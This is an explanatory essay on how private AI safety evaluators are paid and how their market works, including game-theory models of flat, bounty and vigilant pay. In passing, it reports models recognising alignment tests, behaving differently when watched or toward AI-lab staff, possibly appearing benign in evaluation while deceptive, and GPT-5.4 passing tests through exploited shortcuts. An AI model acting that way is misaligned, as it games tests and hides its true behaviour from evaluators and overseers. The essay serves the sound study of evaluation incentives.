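# Pay and market structure for private AI safety evaluators

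## What private AI safety evaluators do and why their quality is hard to judge

A private AI safety evaluator is an organisation, for-profit or nonprofit, that tests another company's AI system or safety practices. The companies tested are frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Evaluators check whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. They also check whether the model itself tends to behave badly, for example by deceiving the people who use or oversee it.

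OpenAI has supported outside testing of its models before release since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies to verify that a slowdown in AI development was real (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, 2026). The same month, Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) described Anthropic and OpenAI expanding their work with evaluators amid doubts about the science and the field's independence. Policymakers also rely on evaluators, whom CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) defines as people "who audit systems on behalf of the companies that create them". Most of the difficulties in this market arise because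 the company being tested often controls who tests it, on what terms and for how much money.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a developer is a few weeks from releasing a new model and wants an outside opinion on whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

The developer and the evaluator first settle the scope. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers, describes three jobs for an evaluator in its 2025 report on third-party assessment: checking the developer's own tests, applying the evaluator's own methods, or lending expertise the developer lacks. The developer chooses the job, its timing and its depth. The evaluator then has to define what it is measuring, which is hard. For example, security researchers often test models on "capture the flag" exercises, but a good score may reflect a real ability to attack networks or only skill at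 puzzles. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluators write down the purpose and the exact ability in question before choosing a test. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten government members.

Evaluators can have three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they can only send prompts and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings. White-box access gives a full view and lets evaluators retrain the model to see what it can be made to do. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluators mostly get black-box access, sometimes with the model's written reasoning included. For some tests, OpenAI has also supplied versions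 with fewer safeguards, which matters because a model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out. Developers have recently offered more access. OpenAI's chief executive promised embedded evaluators (outside staff who work inside the developer) "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive.

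Evaluators also have little time. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

To test a model, evaluators have to draw out the best performance it is capable of, a process they call elicitation. They adjust prompts, supply tools, and build a "harness", the software that lets the model keep notes, retry failed steps and work through a long task. Then they run the tests, repair the broken ones and read samples of what the model did. An evaluator who stops too early can make a model look weaker and safer than it is. In one cyber test by the UK institute, raising the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) improved its performance by up to 59%, and performance was still climbing at 100 million, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy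 third party evaluations* (2026).

The evaluator then writes its report. OpenAI's published contract terms require evaluators to sign a non-disclosure agreement and get OpenAI's written approval before they publish. OpenAI describes this approval step as a review for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The developer usually includes a summary of the report in the system card, the document it publishes with a model to report the model's tests and known risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that system cards often leave out how the evaluator worked, and sometimes its name.

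Finally, the developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and whether to release the model, using the evaluator's findings as one input among several. Those findings sometimes lead to changes. Brundage and colleagues point to safety problems that the US and UK government institutes found in models before release and the developers then fixed. OpenAI changed its worst-case tests of gpt-oss, a model it released for anyone to download, after outside reviewers criticised its methods.

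### Kinds of evaluator and sources of income

Organisations of several kinds do this work:

- A nonprofit evaluator, such as METR, has no owners waiting for a profit and often combines testing with research.
- A venture-backed firm sells tests or testing software, and its investors expect it to grow.
- A consultancy sells the hours of its experts, usually to many clients and for other kinds of checks too.
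- A government institute does similar work with public money and sometimes with deeper access, but it answers to the state and is not a private evaluator.

AI developers can pay private safety evaluators fees or let them use models for free. Donors can give evaluators grants, and governments can award them grants or contracts. Investors can provide capital in the expectation of future sales. Businesses that build on AI models could pay evaluators to check those models, and so could the businesses' insurers.

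Donors and developers supply most of the funding, according to Brundage and colleagues. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline on principle, and it states that no payment depends on the results. Such a payment is a flat fee, so the evaluator earns the same whatever it finds or misses. An arrangement is called "developer-pays" when the company being evaluated pays the evaluator, which it usually also chooses.

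### What a clean report is worth

An evaluator can miss unsafe behaviour in a model, or raise a false alarm by reporting unsafe behaviour that the model does not have. Its detection rate is the probability that it finds unsafe behaviour when there is some to find, so an evaluator with a detection rate of 0.6 misses, on average, four in ten unsafe models.

Evaluators can overestimate what a model can do. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, in the hours a person would need to do them. Its first figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had passed some tests by exploiting shortcuts, and excluding those successes lowered the figure to about 6 hours. But failing to detect a dangerous capability is a greater worry for safety, and it's harder to notice because the resulting report looks the same as one for a safe model.

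An example shows how much depends on the detection rate. Suppose that, before any test, a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has some dangerous behaviour. (The figure is only for illustration.) A high-quality evaluator has paid for the staff, tools and time that a high detection rate requires, and reaches 0.6. A low-quality evaluator has not, and reaches 0.1. Assume for now that neither raises false alarms, and that each tests 1,000 such models, of which 200 are unsafe.

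| Detection rate | Unsafe models it catches | Unsafe models it misses | Clean reports it issues | Chance that a model with a clean report is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 180 | 980 | 18.4% |
| 0.6 | 120 | 80 | 880 | 9.1% |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule. With a prior *p* and a detection rate *d*, the chance that a model is unsafe after a clean report is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). A clean report from the high-quality evaluator cuts that chance by more than half, while one from the low-quality evaluator lowers it only from 20% to 18.4%. If misses were independent, it would take nine clean reports from low-quality evaluators to reassure the reader as much as one from a high-quality evaluator. They probably aren't independent, since evaluators who run the same public tests will tend to miss the same things.

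The reader usually doesn't know which evaluator wrote the report. If the two are equally likely, a clean report leaves the risk at 14%. A clean report is also weak evidence of who wrote it, because both evaluators issue clean reports most of the time. The chance that it came from the low-quality evaluator rises only from 50% to 53%. A finding is far more informative, because six findings in seven come from the high-quality evaluator.

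False alarms complicate that last point. If both evaluators wrongly flag 5% of safe models, the value of a clean report barely changes, but only a third of the low-quality evaluator's findings are now genuine, compared with three quarters of the other's. An evaluator could look diligent by raising many false alarms, so any scheme that rewards findings needs some way to confirm them.

The Frontier Model Forum lists "treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence" among common flaws in safety reasoning. Strictly speaking, a report that finds no problems is always some evidence that there are none, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the evaluation was to find a problem if one existed, and reports don't state that probability.

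To measure an evaluator's accuracy, one would need models whose dangerous behaviour was already established, and the results would have to carry over to the next model. Model behaviour under test makes that doubtful. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. When Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform to avoid restrictions, the model answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its written reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it recognised a test of its alignment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that such signs were so common with Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that Apollo concluded its tests could not offer reliable evidence of alignment.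 Apollo Research (2026) also wrote that a deceptive model could appear benign in evaluations and behave differently once in use.

Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit lab, found a related effect when they varied the identity of the person supposedly talking to a model. Answers differed little on average but became more cautious when that person appeared to work at an AI lab. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. So even an honest and careful evaluator may not know its own detection rate, let alone be able to prove it to a buyer.

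### Evaluation as a credence good

Economists call a service like this a credence good, meaning that the buyer cannot judge its quality even after receiving it. For example, a driver whose mechanic has replaced a part may never learn whether the car needed it. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) notes that even highly regulated companies have exploited such gaps in knowledge, as carmakers did when they falsified emissions data.

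Certification is the usual remedy when buyers can't see a product's quality, since an outsider with inside access can vouch for it. *AI Certification* (2021) separates credence attributes from "Potemkin" attributes, which outsiders cannot identify without inside information, and argues that certification can address both. AI evaluation is meant to serve the same purpose, but outsiders can't see the evaluator's own effort either, such as how long it spent on elicitation, how many transcripts its staff read, and which tests it dropped when time ran out. Non-disclosure terms can keep much of this from everyone except the developer.

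Letting buyers check what work the expert did may not be enough to sustain an honest market. In theory it can be, because buyers could then tell from prices whether the expert has a reason to skimp. But *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) reports that earlier experiments often failed to confirm this, and in its own simulations, with language models as both experts and customers, no customer ever approached an expert. That result gives some reason for doubt, though simulated customers are a weak guide to how AI developers buy tests.

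Better testing costs the evaluator money immediately. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs expertise matching every role on the development team, and people with those skills are scarce. In the example above, raising the detection rate from 0.1 to 0.6 means catching 100 more unsafe models in every 1,000 tested, so the investment changes the report in one evaluation out of ten. Under a flat fee, the evaluator earns the same whether or not the report changes.

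A careful evaluator may be rewarded later, if its own record stays clean while dangerous behaviour surfaces in a released model and someone traces it to a competitor who missed it. That could take months, or never happen. Developers also change their models after release, so it is easy to argue that a later change caused the fault.

An evaluator can even lose business because of the extra findings. It needs good relations with the developer to get access to the next model, which Brundage and colleagues see as an implicit pressure to avoid unwelcome conclusions. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) describes companies "opinion-shopping" for lenient auditors, which can set off a race to the bottom. In the example, the low-quality evaluator issues a clean report 98% of the time and its competitor 88%, so the cheaper evaluator is also more convenient for a developer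 with a launch date.

Some motives do favor thorough testing. A developer that fears a costly accident wants to learn about a flaw before its customers do, and some evaluators care about safety for its own sake and would test thoroughly at a loss for as long as donors funded them. It is much less certain that these motives are strong enough to support good testing across a whole market.

### Who gains from good evaluation and who pays for it

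Most of the value of a good evaluation goes to people outside the contract, which economists call an external benefit. For example, if an evaluator finds that a model would help someone attack a hospital's network and the developer fixes the problem, the hospital benefits without knowing about the evaluation. Brundage and colleagues list other beneficiaries. Businesses and public agencies can adopt a model without each running their own tests, insurers get the data they need to price policies, investors learn what risks they are taking on, and other developers learn which failures to look for in their own models.

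Few of these beneficiaries pay for evaluations. Members of the public each have a small stake and no practical way to pool their money, except through taxes or donations. A bank that builds on a frontier model would like to have it tested, but would prefer that another bank pay, since a published report is just as useful to those who didn't fund it. Insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, but some have excluded harms from AI from their policies, which leaves them little reason to pay for measuring those harms. Even a beneficiary willing to pay can't test an unreleased model without its developer's consent.

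That leaves the developer, which gains something from a good evaluation but bears all the delay and embarrassment when one finds a problem. A careful developer also competes with less careful ones that can make similar safety claims for less money. Donors have filled part of the funding gap, though Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls their support unpredictable and insufficient as demand for independent assessment grows.

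Hiring another specialist or spending another week on elicitation therefore costs an evaluator money but may not affect its income. What pay and market rules would make it worthwhile for an evaluator to invest in finding problems?

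## A game-theory model of three ways to pay evaluators

*Both Eyes Open* (2023), by Bova, Di Stefano and Han of Teesside University in England, uses game theory to model almost exactly this problem. A government wants private evaluators to test AI developers well and is willing to pay for it, but can't tell a high-quality evaluator from a low-quality one. The three had in mind "regulatory markets", a proposal that governments make developers buy oversight from licensed private firms. Bova's journal version, *Both eyes open* (2024), applies the same mathematics to auditing in general.

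The government in the model can pay evaluators in three ways. A flat fee goes to every evaluator and never changes. Bounty pay (called "adversarial" in the journal version) goes only to an evaluator that catches unsafe behaviour. Vigilant pay goes to every evaluator by default, but the government takes it back from any that turn out to have missed something. The authors conclude that flat fees don't improve quality, that bounties look cheap but destroy the market for good evaluation, and that vigilant pay largely works. Most of that argument depends on one row of a payoff table.

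### The order of play

The evaluator moves first, choosing high or low quality. Developers see which kind of evaluator they are dealing with, and only then decide how to behave. They have three strategies:

- always develop safely;
- never develop safely;
- develop safely under a high-quality evaluator and unsafely under a low-quality one.

Most of the model's results come from the conditional strategy. A developer that follows it works out what it can get away with based on who is doing the testing, rather than trying to fool the test.

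Before any government payment, a high-quality evaluator makes a net profit of −1 for each developer it tests, and a low-quality one makes 0. The units are arbitrary, and only the gap matters. Bova and colleagues attribute it to the cost of good evaluation and to developers' likely willingness to pay more for leniency. The government's payment, *g*, is 1.2. The detection rate is 0.6 for high-quality evaluators and 0 for low-quality ones.

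### What each kind of evaluator earns

The net profits for high and low quality are *r*ₕ and *r*ₗ, respectively, and the detection rates are *p*ₕ and *p*ₗ. The evaluator expects to earn the following.

| Developers are | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | *r*ₕ | *r*ₗ | *r*ₕ + *g* | *r*ₗ + *g* |
| Always unsafe | *r*ₕ + *gp*ₕ | *r*ₗ + *gp*ₗ | *r*ₕ + *gp*ₕ² | *r*ₗ + *gp*ₗ² |
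| Conditionally safe | *r*ₕ | *r*ₗ + *gp*ₗ | *r*ₕ + *g* | *r*ₗ + *gp*ₗ² |

A flat fee adds *g* to the evaluator's payoff in every case. A bounty adds *g* times the chance of a catch when developers are unsafe, and nothing when they are safe, because there is nothing to catch. Vigilant pay adds the full *g* when developers are safe, because the evaluator has no violation to miss.

The squares appear because developers race in pairs. Under vigilant pay, a single miss loses the evaluator its payment, so an evaluator facing two unsafe developers is paid only if it catches both. With a detection rate of 0.6 and independent chances, that happens 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. The paper doesn't derive the square, but this reading fits its set-up. The conditionally safe row mixes the other two, since these developers are safe under a high-quality evaluator and unsafe under a low-quality one.

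With the paper's numbers:

| Developers are | Flat fee, high / low | Bounty, high / low | Vigilant, high / low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 0.2 / 1.2 | −1 / 0 | 0.2 / 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | 0.2 / 1.2 | −0.28 / 0 | −0.57 / 0 |
| Conditionally safe | 0.2 / 1.2 | −1 / 0 | 0.2 / 0 |

The low-quality evaluator earns more in eight of these nine comparisons. The exception is vigilant pay with conditionally safe developers, where the high-quality evaluator earns 0.2 and the low-quality one earns nothing. Under a flat fee, the gap between the two is the same for every type of developer. A bounty works worst with developers that adapt, because the high-quality evaluator deters them from unsafe behavior, finds nothing, and earns no bounty to cover its costs.

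Vigilant pay makes quality worthwhile against adaptive developers when

*r*ₕ + *g* > *r*ₗ + *gp*ₗ².

Moving the terms in *g* to one side gives *g*(1 − *p*ₗ²) > *r*ₗ − *r*ₕ, and so

*g* > (*r*ₗ − *r*ₕ) / (1 − *p*ₗ²).

If the low-quality evaluator never catches anything, the payment only has to exceed the profit gap, which is 1 here. The payment has to be larger if the low-quality evaluator is fairly competent, because it then keeps its payment more often.

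| Detection rate of the low-quality evaluator | Payment needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.01 |
| 0.3 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 0.8 | 2.78 |

At *g* = 1.2, high-quality evaluation is no longer profitable once the low-quality evaluator catches more than about 41% of unsafe developers. The high-quality detection rate doesn't appear in the formula. It has to be high enough to deter developers from unsafe behaviour, but once it does, the evaluator has no unsafe behaviour left to find, and the government is paying for deterrence.

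Against developers that are always unsafe, high-quality evaluation is worthwhile under a bounty only if 0.6*g* > 1 (*g* above 1.67), and under vigilant pay only if 0.36*g* > 1 (*g* above 2.78). So where deterrence fails, a bounty is the cheaper way to buy good evaluation. In Bova's journal version, high quality becomes attractive against these developers at *g* = 2, which the payoff table doesn't support. If the 0.6 weren't squared to give 0.36, the threshold would be 1.67, so the simulation may have used a slightly different formula from the printed one.

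### Why developers need deterring

The developers' side of the model comes from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019; journal version 2020). Developers race for a large prize. Skipping safety work makes a developer *s* times faster but risks a disaster that wipes out its winnings.

Assume the prize is so large that other costs hardly matter. Winnings are measured per unit of time, with the prize set to 1. Two safe developers split the prize, so each expects ½. Two unsafe developers also split it, but they reach it *s* times sooner and keep it only if they avoid disaster, so each expects ½*s*(1 − risk). Both developers are therefore better off if both are safe than if both are unsafe when the disaster risk is above 1 − 1/*s*.

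Competition pulls the other way. An unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, worth *s*(1 − risk), and leaves its competitor nothing. When developers learn by copying whoever does well, the strategy that tends to win is the one that does better against an even mix of opponents. Safety passes that test only if

½ + 0 > *s*(1 − risk) + ½*s*(1 − risk),

which means a risk above 1 − 1/(3*s*). Between the two thresholds lies what Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone, where society prefers safety and competition selects unsafe conduct. For *s* = 1.5 the zone runs from a risk of 33% to one of 78%. Below it, the model counts speed as the better choice for everyone.

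Both versions of the Bova paper misprint these conditions. They define *p* as the chance of avoiding disaster, then state that society prefers safety when *p* > 1/*s* and that competition selects it when *p* > 1/(3*s*). Both inequalities should be reversed. As printed, they imply that society prefers caution when disaster is unlikely, and the paper's main example, with a 60% risk and *s* = 1.5, falls outside the dilemma zone, although the paper places it inside. The table of developer payoffs also omits a factor of *s* from the winnings of an unsafe developer that beats a safe one. Neither error changes the argument.

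With that factor restored, the main example shows how the deterrent works. The prize is worth 100 per round and safety costs 1. An evaluator that catches an unsafe developer slows it to half the speed of a safe one, which still leaves it a one-in-three chance of beating a safe competitor.

| Evaluator | Developer's choice | Payoff if competitor is safe | Payoff if competitor is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
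| Low quality | Safe | 49 | −1 |
| Low quality | Unsafe | 60 | 30 |
| High quality | Safe | 49 | 39 |
| High quality | Unsafe | 44 | 25 |

With a low-quality evaluator, a developer does better by being unsafe, whether its competitor is safe or unsafe. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer gets 30 if both are unsafe but would get 49 if both were safe. A high-quality evaluator makes being safe the better choice in both cases, even though it misses four in ten unsafe developers.

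### What happens over time

Bova and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, in which strategies spread by imitation rather than by players working out their best move. The model has 50 evaluators and 50 developers. Every so often, one of them looks at a random peer and may copy its strategy, and the chance of copying rises with the difference between their payoffs. Very rarely, one tries a strategy at random, and that strategy either dies out or takes over before the next such experiment. Almost all the time, therefore, the evaluators all share one strategy and the developers all share one of theirs. With two strategies for evaluators and three for developers, the market has six possible states, and Bova and colleagues calculate what share of the time it spends in each.

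Under bounty pay, no evaluator invests in quality in the long run, and developers act as if evaluators didn't exist. When evaluators are low-quality and developers are unsafe, an evaluator that upgrades loses 0.28, even with plenty of unsafe behaviour to catch. If upgrading spreads anyway, developers become safe or conditionally safe, evaluators run out of unsafe behaviour to catch, and the loss from upgrading grows to 1. Evaluators then stop investing in quality, and unsafe behaviour returns. Fully rational players who reasoned backwards from the last move would reach the same outcome.

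This result needs a qualification, because a bounty of 1.2 is too small to support high-quality evaluators even in a market full of unsafe developers. Bova's journal version dismisses larger bounties, arguing that they can't change what developers do. That is right for developers already following the conditional strategy, since a high-quality evaluator never collects the bounty from them, however large it is. But conditional and always-unsafe developers behave identically under low-quality evaluators, so a market can drift from conditional developers to always-unsafe ones. A bounty above 1.67 would then bring high-quality evaluators back for a while.

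Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, found a similar cycle in a related model that adds the users of AI. Its regulators, which may be private audit firms, earn a reward for catching unsafe developers. In one set of simulations, the reward was 1.5 after the cost of punishing, and enforcement cost 0.5. If users always trust the technology, enforcing is profitable for regulators when more than a third of developers are unsafe, and complying is profitable for developers when more than a third of regulators enforce. Neither side settles, because enforcement makes developers safe, which makes enforcement unprofitable, and unsafe development returns once regulators stop enforcing. A big bounty would therefore probably produce alternating periods of vigilance and neglect, which is better than nothing but offers little protection if a dangerous model arrives during a period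 of neglect.

Vigilant pay does much better in the original model, but it doesn't permanently eliminate unsafe developers. Once evaluators are good, conditionally safe and always-safe developers behave the same way and earn the same amount, so the population can drift toward always safe. Low-quality evaluators then earn 1.2 and high-quality ones 0.2, because developers no longer do anything that a low-quality evaluator could miss. As a result, evaluators become complacent and unsafe developers return.

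The market can also get stuck with low-quality evaluators. When every developer is unsafe, an upgraded evaluator still misses so much that it forfeits its payment most of the time, and it loses 0.57. Upgrading becomes profitable only after developers have drifted to the conditional strategy, which costs them nothing while evaluators are low-quality. In the simulations, many but not all evaluators in the dilemma zone are therefore high-quality, and some unsafe development remains.

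Bova's journal version reports that mixing the two kinds of pay completely destabilises the market when even 20% of the money is paid as bounties, but weakens it only slightly at 10%. The payoff table suggests that this is because a high-quality evaluator facing conditionally safe developers collects only the vigilant part of its pay. With a total payment of 1.2, that part is 0.96 at a 20% bounty, just short of the profit gap of 1, and 1.08 at a 10% bounty. The breaking point is a bounty share of one sixth. If the total payment were 2, an evaluator on a 20% bounty would still collect 1.6 in vigilant pay, so the finding looks more like a problem with tight budgets than with small bounties in general.

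### How good should evaluators be, and how much should they earn?

In the paper, a detection rate of about 0.6 under vigilant pay best aligned developers' choices with society's preferences. Putting the paper's numbers into the corrected payoffs shows why. With *s* = 1.5 and no evaluator, developers choose safety only when the risk of disaster is above 78%. A detection rate of 0.6 lowers that threshold to about 43%, near the 33% at which society starts to prefer safety. At 0.8, developers choose safety even if the risk is zero. The paper calls this overregulation, meaning that evaluators slow developers down when society would prefer speed.

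The surprising result that an evaluator can be too good at finding problems depends on defining society's payoff as the developers' total payoff. In the model, a disaster harms nobody else, and in the basic version it doesn't even harm the competing developer.

The same definition explains why too large a payment does harm. Raising *g* keeps evaluators at high quality even when they fail to deter anyone, so they go on catching and slowing developers for whom speed is the better choice in the model. The paper measures this by averaging welfare evenly over every disaster risk from 0 to 100% and every speed advantage from 1 to 5. By Han and colleagues' formulas, speed is the better choice in about 60% of that range, and only about 27% of it lies in the dilemma zone, so generous payments were bound to do poorly on this average. The best payment was just above the profit gap, where welfare jumps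 because high quality becomes profitable for evaluators.

Bova and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions depend heavily on these beliefs. In an example about language models, they assume a disaster risk of around 50% and a speed advantage of around 4. The dilemma zone then starts at a risk of 75%, above the assumed risk, so evaluators would mostly be a hindrance. But when they add harm to outsiders worth 20% of the benefit of having the technology early, overregulation stops being an important concern, and larger payments and higher detection rates become easy to justify. Most worry about frontier AI concerns harm to outsiders, so this version seems more relevant. Bova and colleagues advise encouraging as high a detection rate as possible and, if it ever gets too high, being more lenient with the developers caught.

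The paper compares private evaluators with a public regulator that does the testing itself and has the same detection rate of 0.6. The regulator removed unsafe behaviour from the dilemma zone completely, which private evaluators never managed. But it also kept enforcing where the model favours speed, which caused a large loss of welfare there. Private evaluators do better overall because they stop enforcing when deterrence doesn't work, and the government stops paying them. That advantage depends on the assumptions that a public regulator can never ease off and that no outsiders suffer. If outsiders were seriously harmed, the regulator's continued enforcement would look more worthwhile. The paper treats private evaluation as a complement to government regulation, since someone has to set the targets and check the evaluators.

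The number of developers also matters. Bova's journal version reports that cutting the evaluators from 50 to 10 changed nothing, but that cutting the developers from 50 to 10 made their behaviour noisier. High quality became rarer in the dilemma zone, where it does some good, and more common where risks were low. The paper acknowledges that evaluation might then not be enough to protect the public. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so the case with fewer developers is the relevant one. In Han and colleagues' model, having more than two teams in a race widens the dilemma zone, because it takes only one reckless team to win.

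### Assumptions that vigilant pay depends on

*Developers can see an evaluator's quality and the government can't.* This could happen because a developer watches the evaluator at work, while an official may see only the report. Vigilant pay depends heavily on this assumption. If developers couldn't see quality, no single evaluator could deter any of them by upgrading, and the conditionally safe row would drop out of the table. Low quality would then earn more at *g* = 1.2, whatever mix of safe and unsafe developers the evaluator faced.

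Larger payments could still support some quality, but the game would become an inspection game, in which some unsafe behaviour always remains because inspectors would otherwise have no reason to look. With hidden quality and a bounty of 5, for example, evaluators would be indifferent about upgrading when a third of developers were unsafe, since 5 × 0.6 × ⅓ = 1. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes the general result as the "paradox of penalties", in which a heavier penalty for the inspected party only makes inspection rarer, while compliance depends on the inspector's own payoffs. Bova and colleagues suggest that if quality is very expensive, the government may be able to recognise it before any evaluation takes place and tailor its payments accordingly.

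*The government finds out about misses.* In the model it always does. Let *q* be the chance that it learns of a miss. A low-quality evaluator with a detection rate of zero then keeps its payment with probability 1 − *q*, and the condition for quality to pay becomes

*g* > (*r*ₗ − *r*ₕ) / *q*.

At a payment of 1.2, the government has to discover at least five out of six misses. If it discovers half, the payment has to exceed 2, and if it discovers one in ten, the payment has to exceed 10. Misses are hard to trace, so one in ten doesn't seem absurdly pessimistic.

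The paper acknowledges that vigilant pay needs a government able to monitor developers independently. It suggests that the government could estimate detection rates from evaluations in related sectors. It also notes that successful deterrence would make this harder by leaving few incidents to learn from. Officials could judge evaluators on how well they spot smaller lapses, provided that the methods for finding small lapses also work on large ones. The paper doesn't resolve the objection that a government might discover its evaluators' performance too late to change course.

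A single detection rate may also be too simple. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models the rate as a function of the severity of the danger being tested for. An evaluator could therefore have an excellent record on minor problems but a poor one on the most severe.

The model assumes that evaluators can afford to lose a payment. A high-quality evaluator earns 0.2 when it keeps its payment and loses 1 when it doesn't, so one lost payment wipes out the profit from five others. The evaluator makes a profit only if the government takes back fewer than one payment in six. A large firm could spread that risk over many clients, but a small nonprofit with three evaluations a year couldn't. Bova and colleagues agree that it would be odd to run a business that could go under after failing once to detect unsafe behaviour, and they say governments may have to pay evaluators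 extra to take part.

The journal version also models fines for evaluators after a disaster. A high enough fine eliminates low-quality evaluation at all but the lowest risks. But it works only if careful evaluators rarely have to pay it. Otherwise, the authors expect that nobody would enter the market. Insurers may be better able to bear such losses, and AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance partly because insurers would then risk their own capital on their assessments.

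*Developers learn by copying each other.* The authors concede that large companies may plan ahead more than this, but defend imitation as a useful first approximation. This assumption matters less than the others. Far-sighted players would still ruin the bounty scheme, and vigilant pay would work better with them than it does in the simulations because they wouldn't drift. The model lacks evidence from real behaviour. Teesside University's *An empirical study of safe development behaviours*, a project to test such predictions that began in May 2023, lists one output, the Bova paper itself. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), language models play users, developers and regulators in a version of the Alalawi game, but this is a poor substitute for observing companies.

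The model also leaves out false alarms. The paper notes that bounty pay would tempt evaluators to fake or exaggerate findings, especially once developers became safe and real findings grew scarce. It doesn't raise the same concern about vigilant pay, but an evaluator that flagged every AI model it tested would never miss a problem, so it would never have to return its payment. Vigilant pay therefore needs a check on false findings as well as on misses.

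### Reputation as a hidden bounty

Bova and colleagues warn that even without formal government bounties, a reputation system works as bounty pay if it gives high ratings to evaluators that catch unsafe developers, especially when those ratings determine who gets lucrative work later.

This trap is easy to fall into because buyers have good reason to favour evaluators with famous findings. A finding is much stronger evidence of an evaluator's quality than a clean report is. But an evaluator good enough to keep its clients honest will have few findings to show, so it will lose work to one whose clients still misbehave. The paper recommends that reputation systems reward truthfulness directly, but it doesn't work out how.

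Bova's journal version distinguishes bounty pay in its model from bug bounties, the prizes software companies offer outsiders for reporting security flaws. A company running such a programme wants to know about the flaws and suffers little when someone finds one, so it has no reason to hide them or to behave differently when a skilled researcher is looking. The authors think the same programme would probably start to work like the model's bounty pay if a regulator began to punish developers on the basis of bug-bounty reports.

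Reputation can also encourage good evaluation if customers care about an evaluator's record rather than how many problems it catches. In Alalawi and colleagues' model, regulators earn money only when people adopt AI, and users can refuse to adopt AI overseen by a regulator with a bad reputation. A regulator that enforces then gains 4 from adoption. If enforcement costs 0.5, it keeps enforcing even when every developer is safe, which is when bounties fail. If enforcement costs 5, it stops enforcing, and the arrangement can leave fewer people using AI than before. This is only partly encouraging for evaluators, because testing frontier models is expensive and the model assumes that the public already knows which regulators are good.

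*Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) addresses how the public would know by adding a "commentariat" that can investigate developers or act as a watchdog over regulators. Users can follow its recommendations. But good commentary also costs money, so the problem of paying for quality that outsiders can't see applies to commentators too.

The original model also leaves out the possibility that developers reward evaluators for favourable reports. The government's payment is the only reward that depends on what an evaluator does after choosing its quality. Bova and colleagues argue that a developer would find it hard to collude with many evaluators at once. But they admit that if being first to market is worth enough, a developer's rewards for approval could exceed anything the government pays.

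## Models of markets where the inspected company pays the inspector

In the Bova model, a government payment gives evaluators a reason to investigate thoroughly. An evaluator without government or donor funding depends on fees from developers. Economists have studied similar arrangements in accounting and credit rating for decades, and much of their work builds on "The Market for 'Lemons'", a paper about used cars.

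### Why good evaluators may leave the market

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, modeled a market in which sellers know whether their cars are good and buyers don't. Buyers offer a price based on the average quality of the cars for sale. Owners of good cars find that price too low and don't sell, so the average quality falls and buyers offer even less.

Suppose a high-quality evaluation costs $1 million and is worth $1.5 million to a buyer who can recognise it, while a low-quality one costs $200,000 and is worth $300,000. (The figures are invented.) If buyers can't tell the two apart and half of evaluators are high-quality, a buyer will pay at most the average value, $900,000. That doesn't cover the cost of a high-quality evaluation, so high-quality evaluators leave the market or lower their standards. Buyers then expect low quality and pay at most $300,000. To survive, high-quality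 evaluators would have to make up at least about 58% of the market.

Akerlof's own example ends with no trade at all. The quality of cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2, and buyers value every car 50% more than its owner does, so every car ought to change hands. But at any price *p*, only owners who value their car at less than *p* will sell. The average car on offer is then worth *p*/2 to its owner and ¾*p* to a buyer, so buyers refuse to pay *p*, whatever the price. If evaluators' costs ranged evenly from zero to $2 million, and buyers valued each evaluation at 50% more than its cost, a fee of $2 million would fall to $1.5 million, then to $1.1 million, and after five rounds to less than $500,000, with the most thorough evaluators leaving first.

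Unlike a car, an evaluator can choose its own quality, so even a market in which 80% of evaluators are high-quality is fragile. Buyers would pay up to $1.26 million, and an evaluator that quietly cut its standards would collect the same fee and save $800,000. Akerlof observes that when buyers judge by the average, the returns to good quality go mainly to sellers as a group rather than to the seller who provided it.

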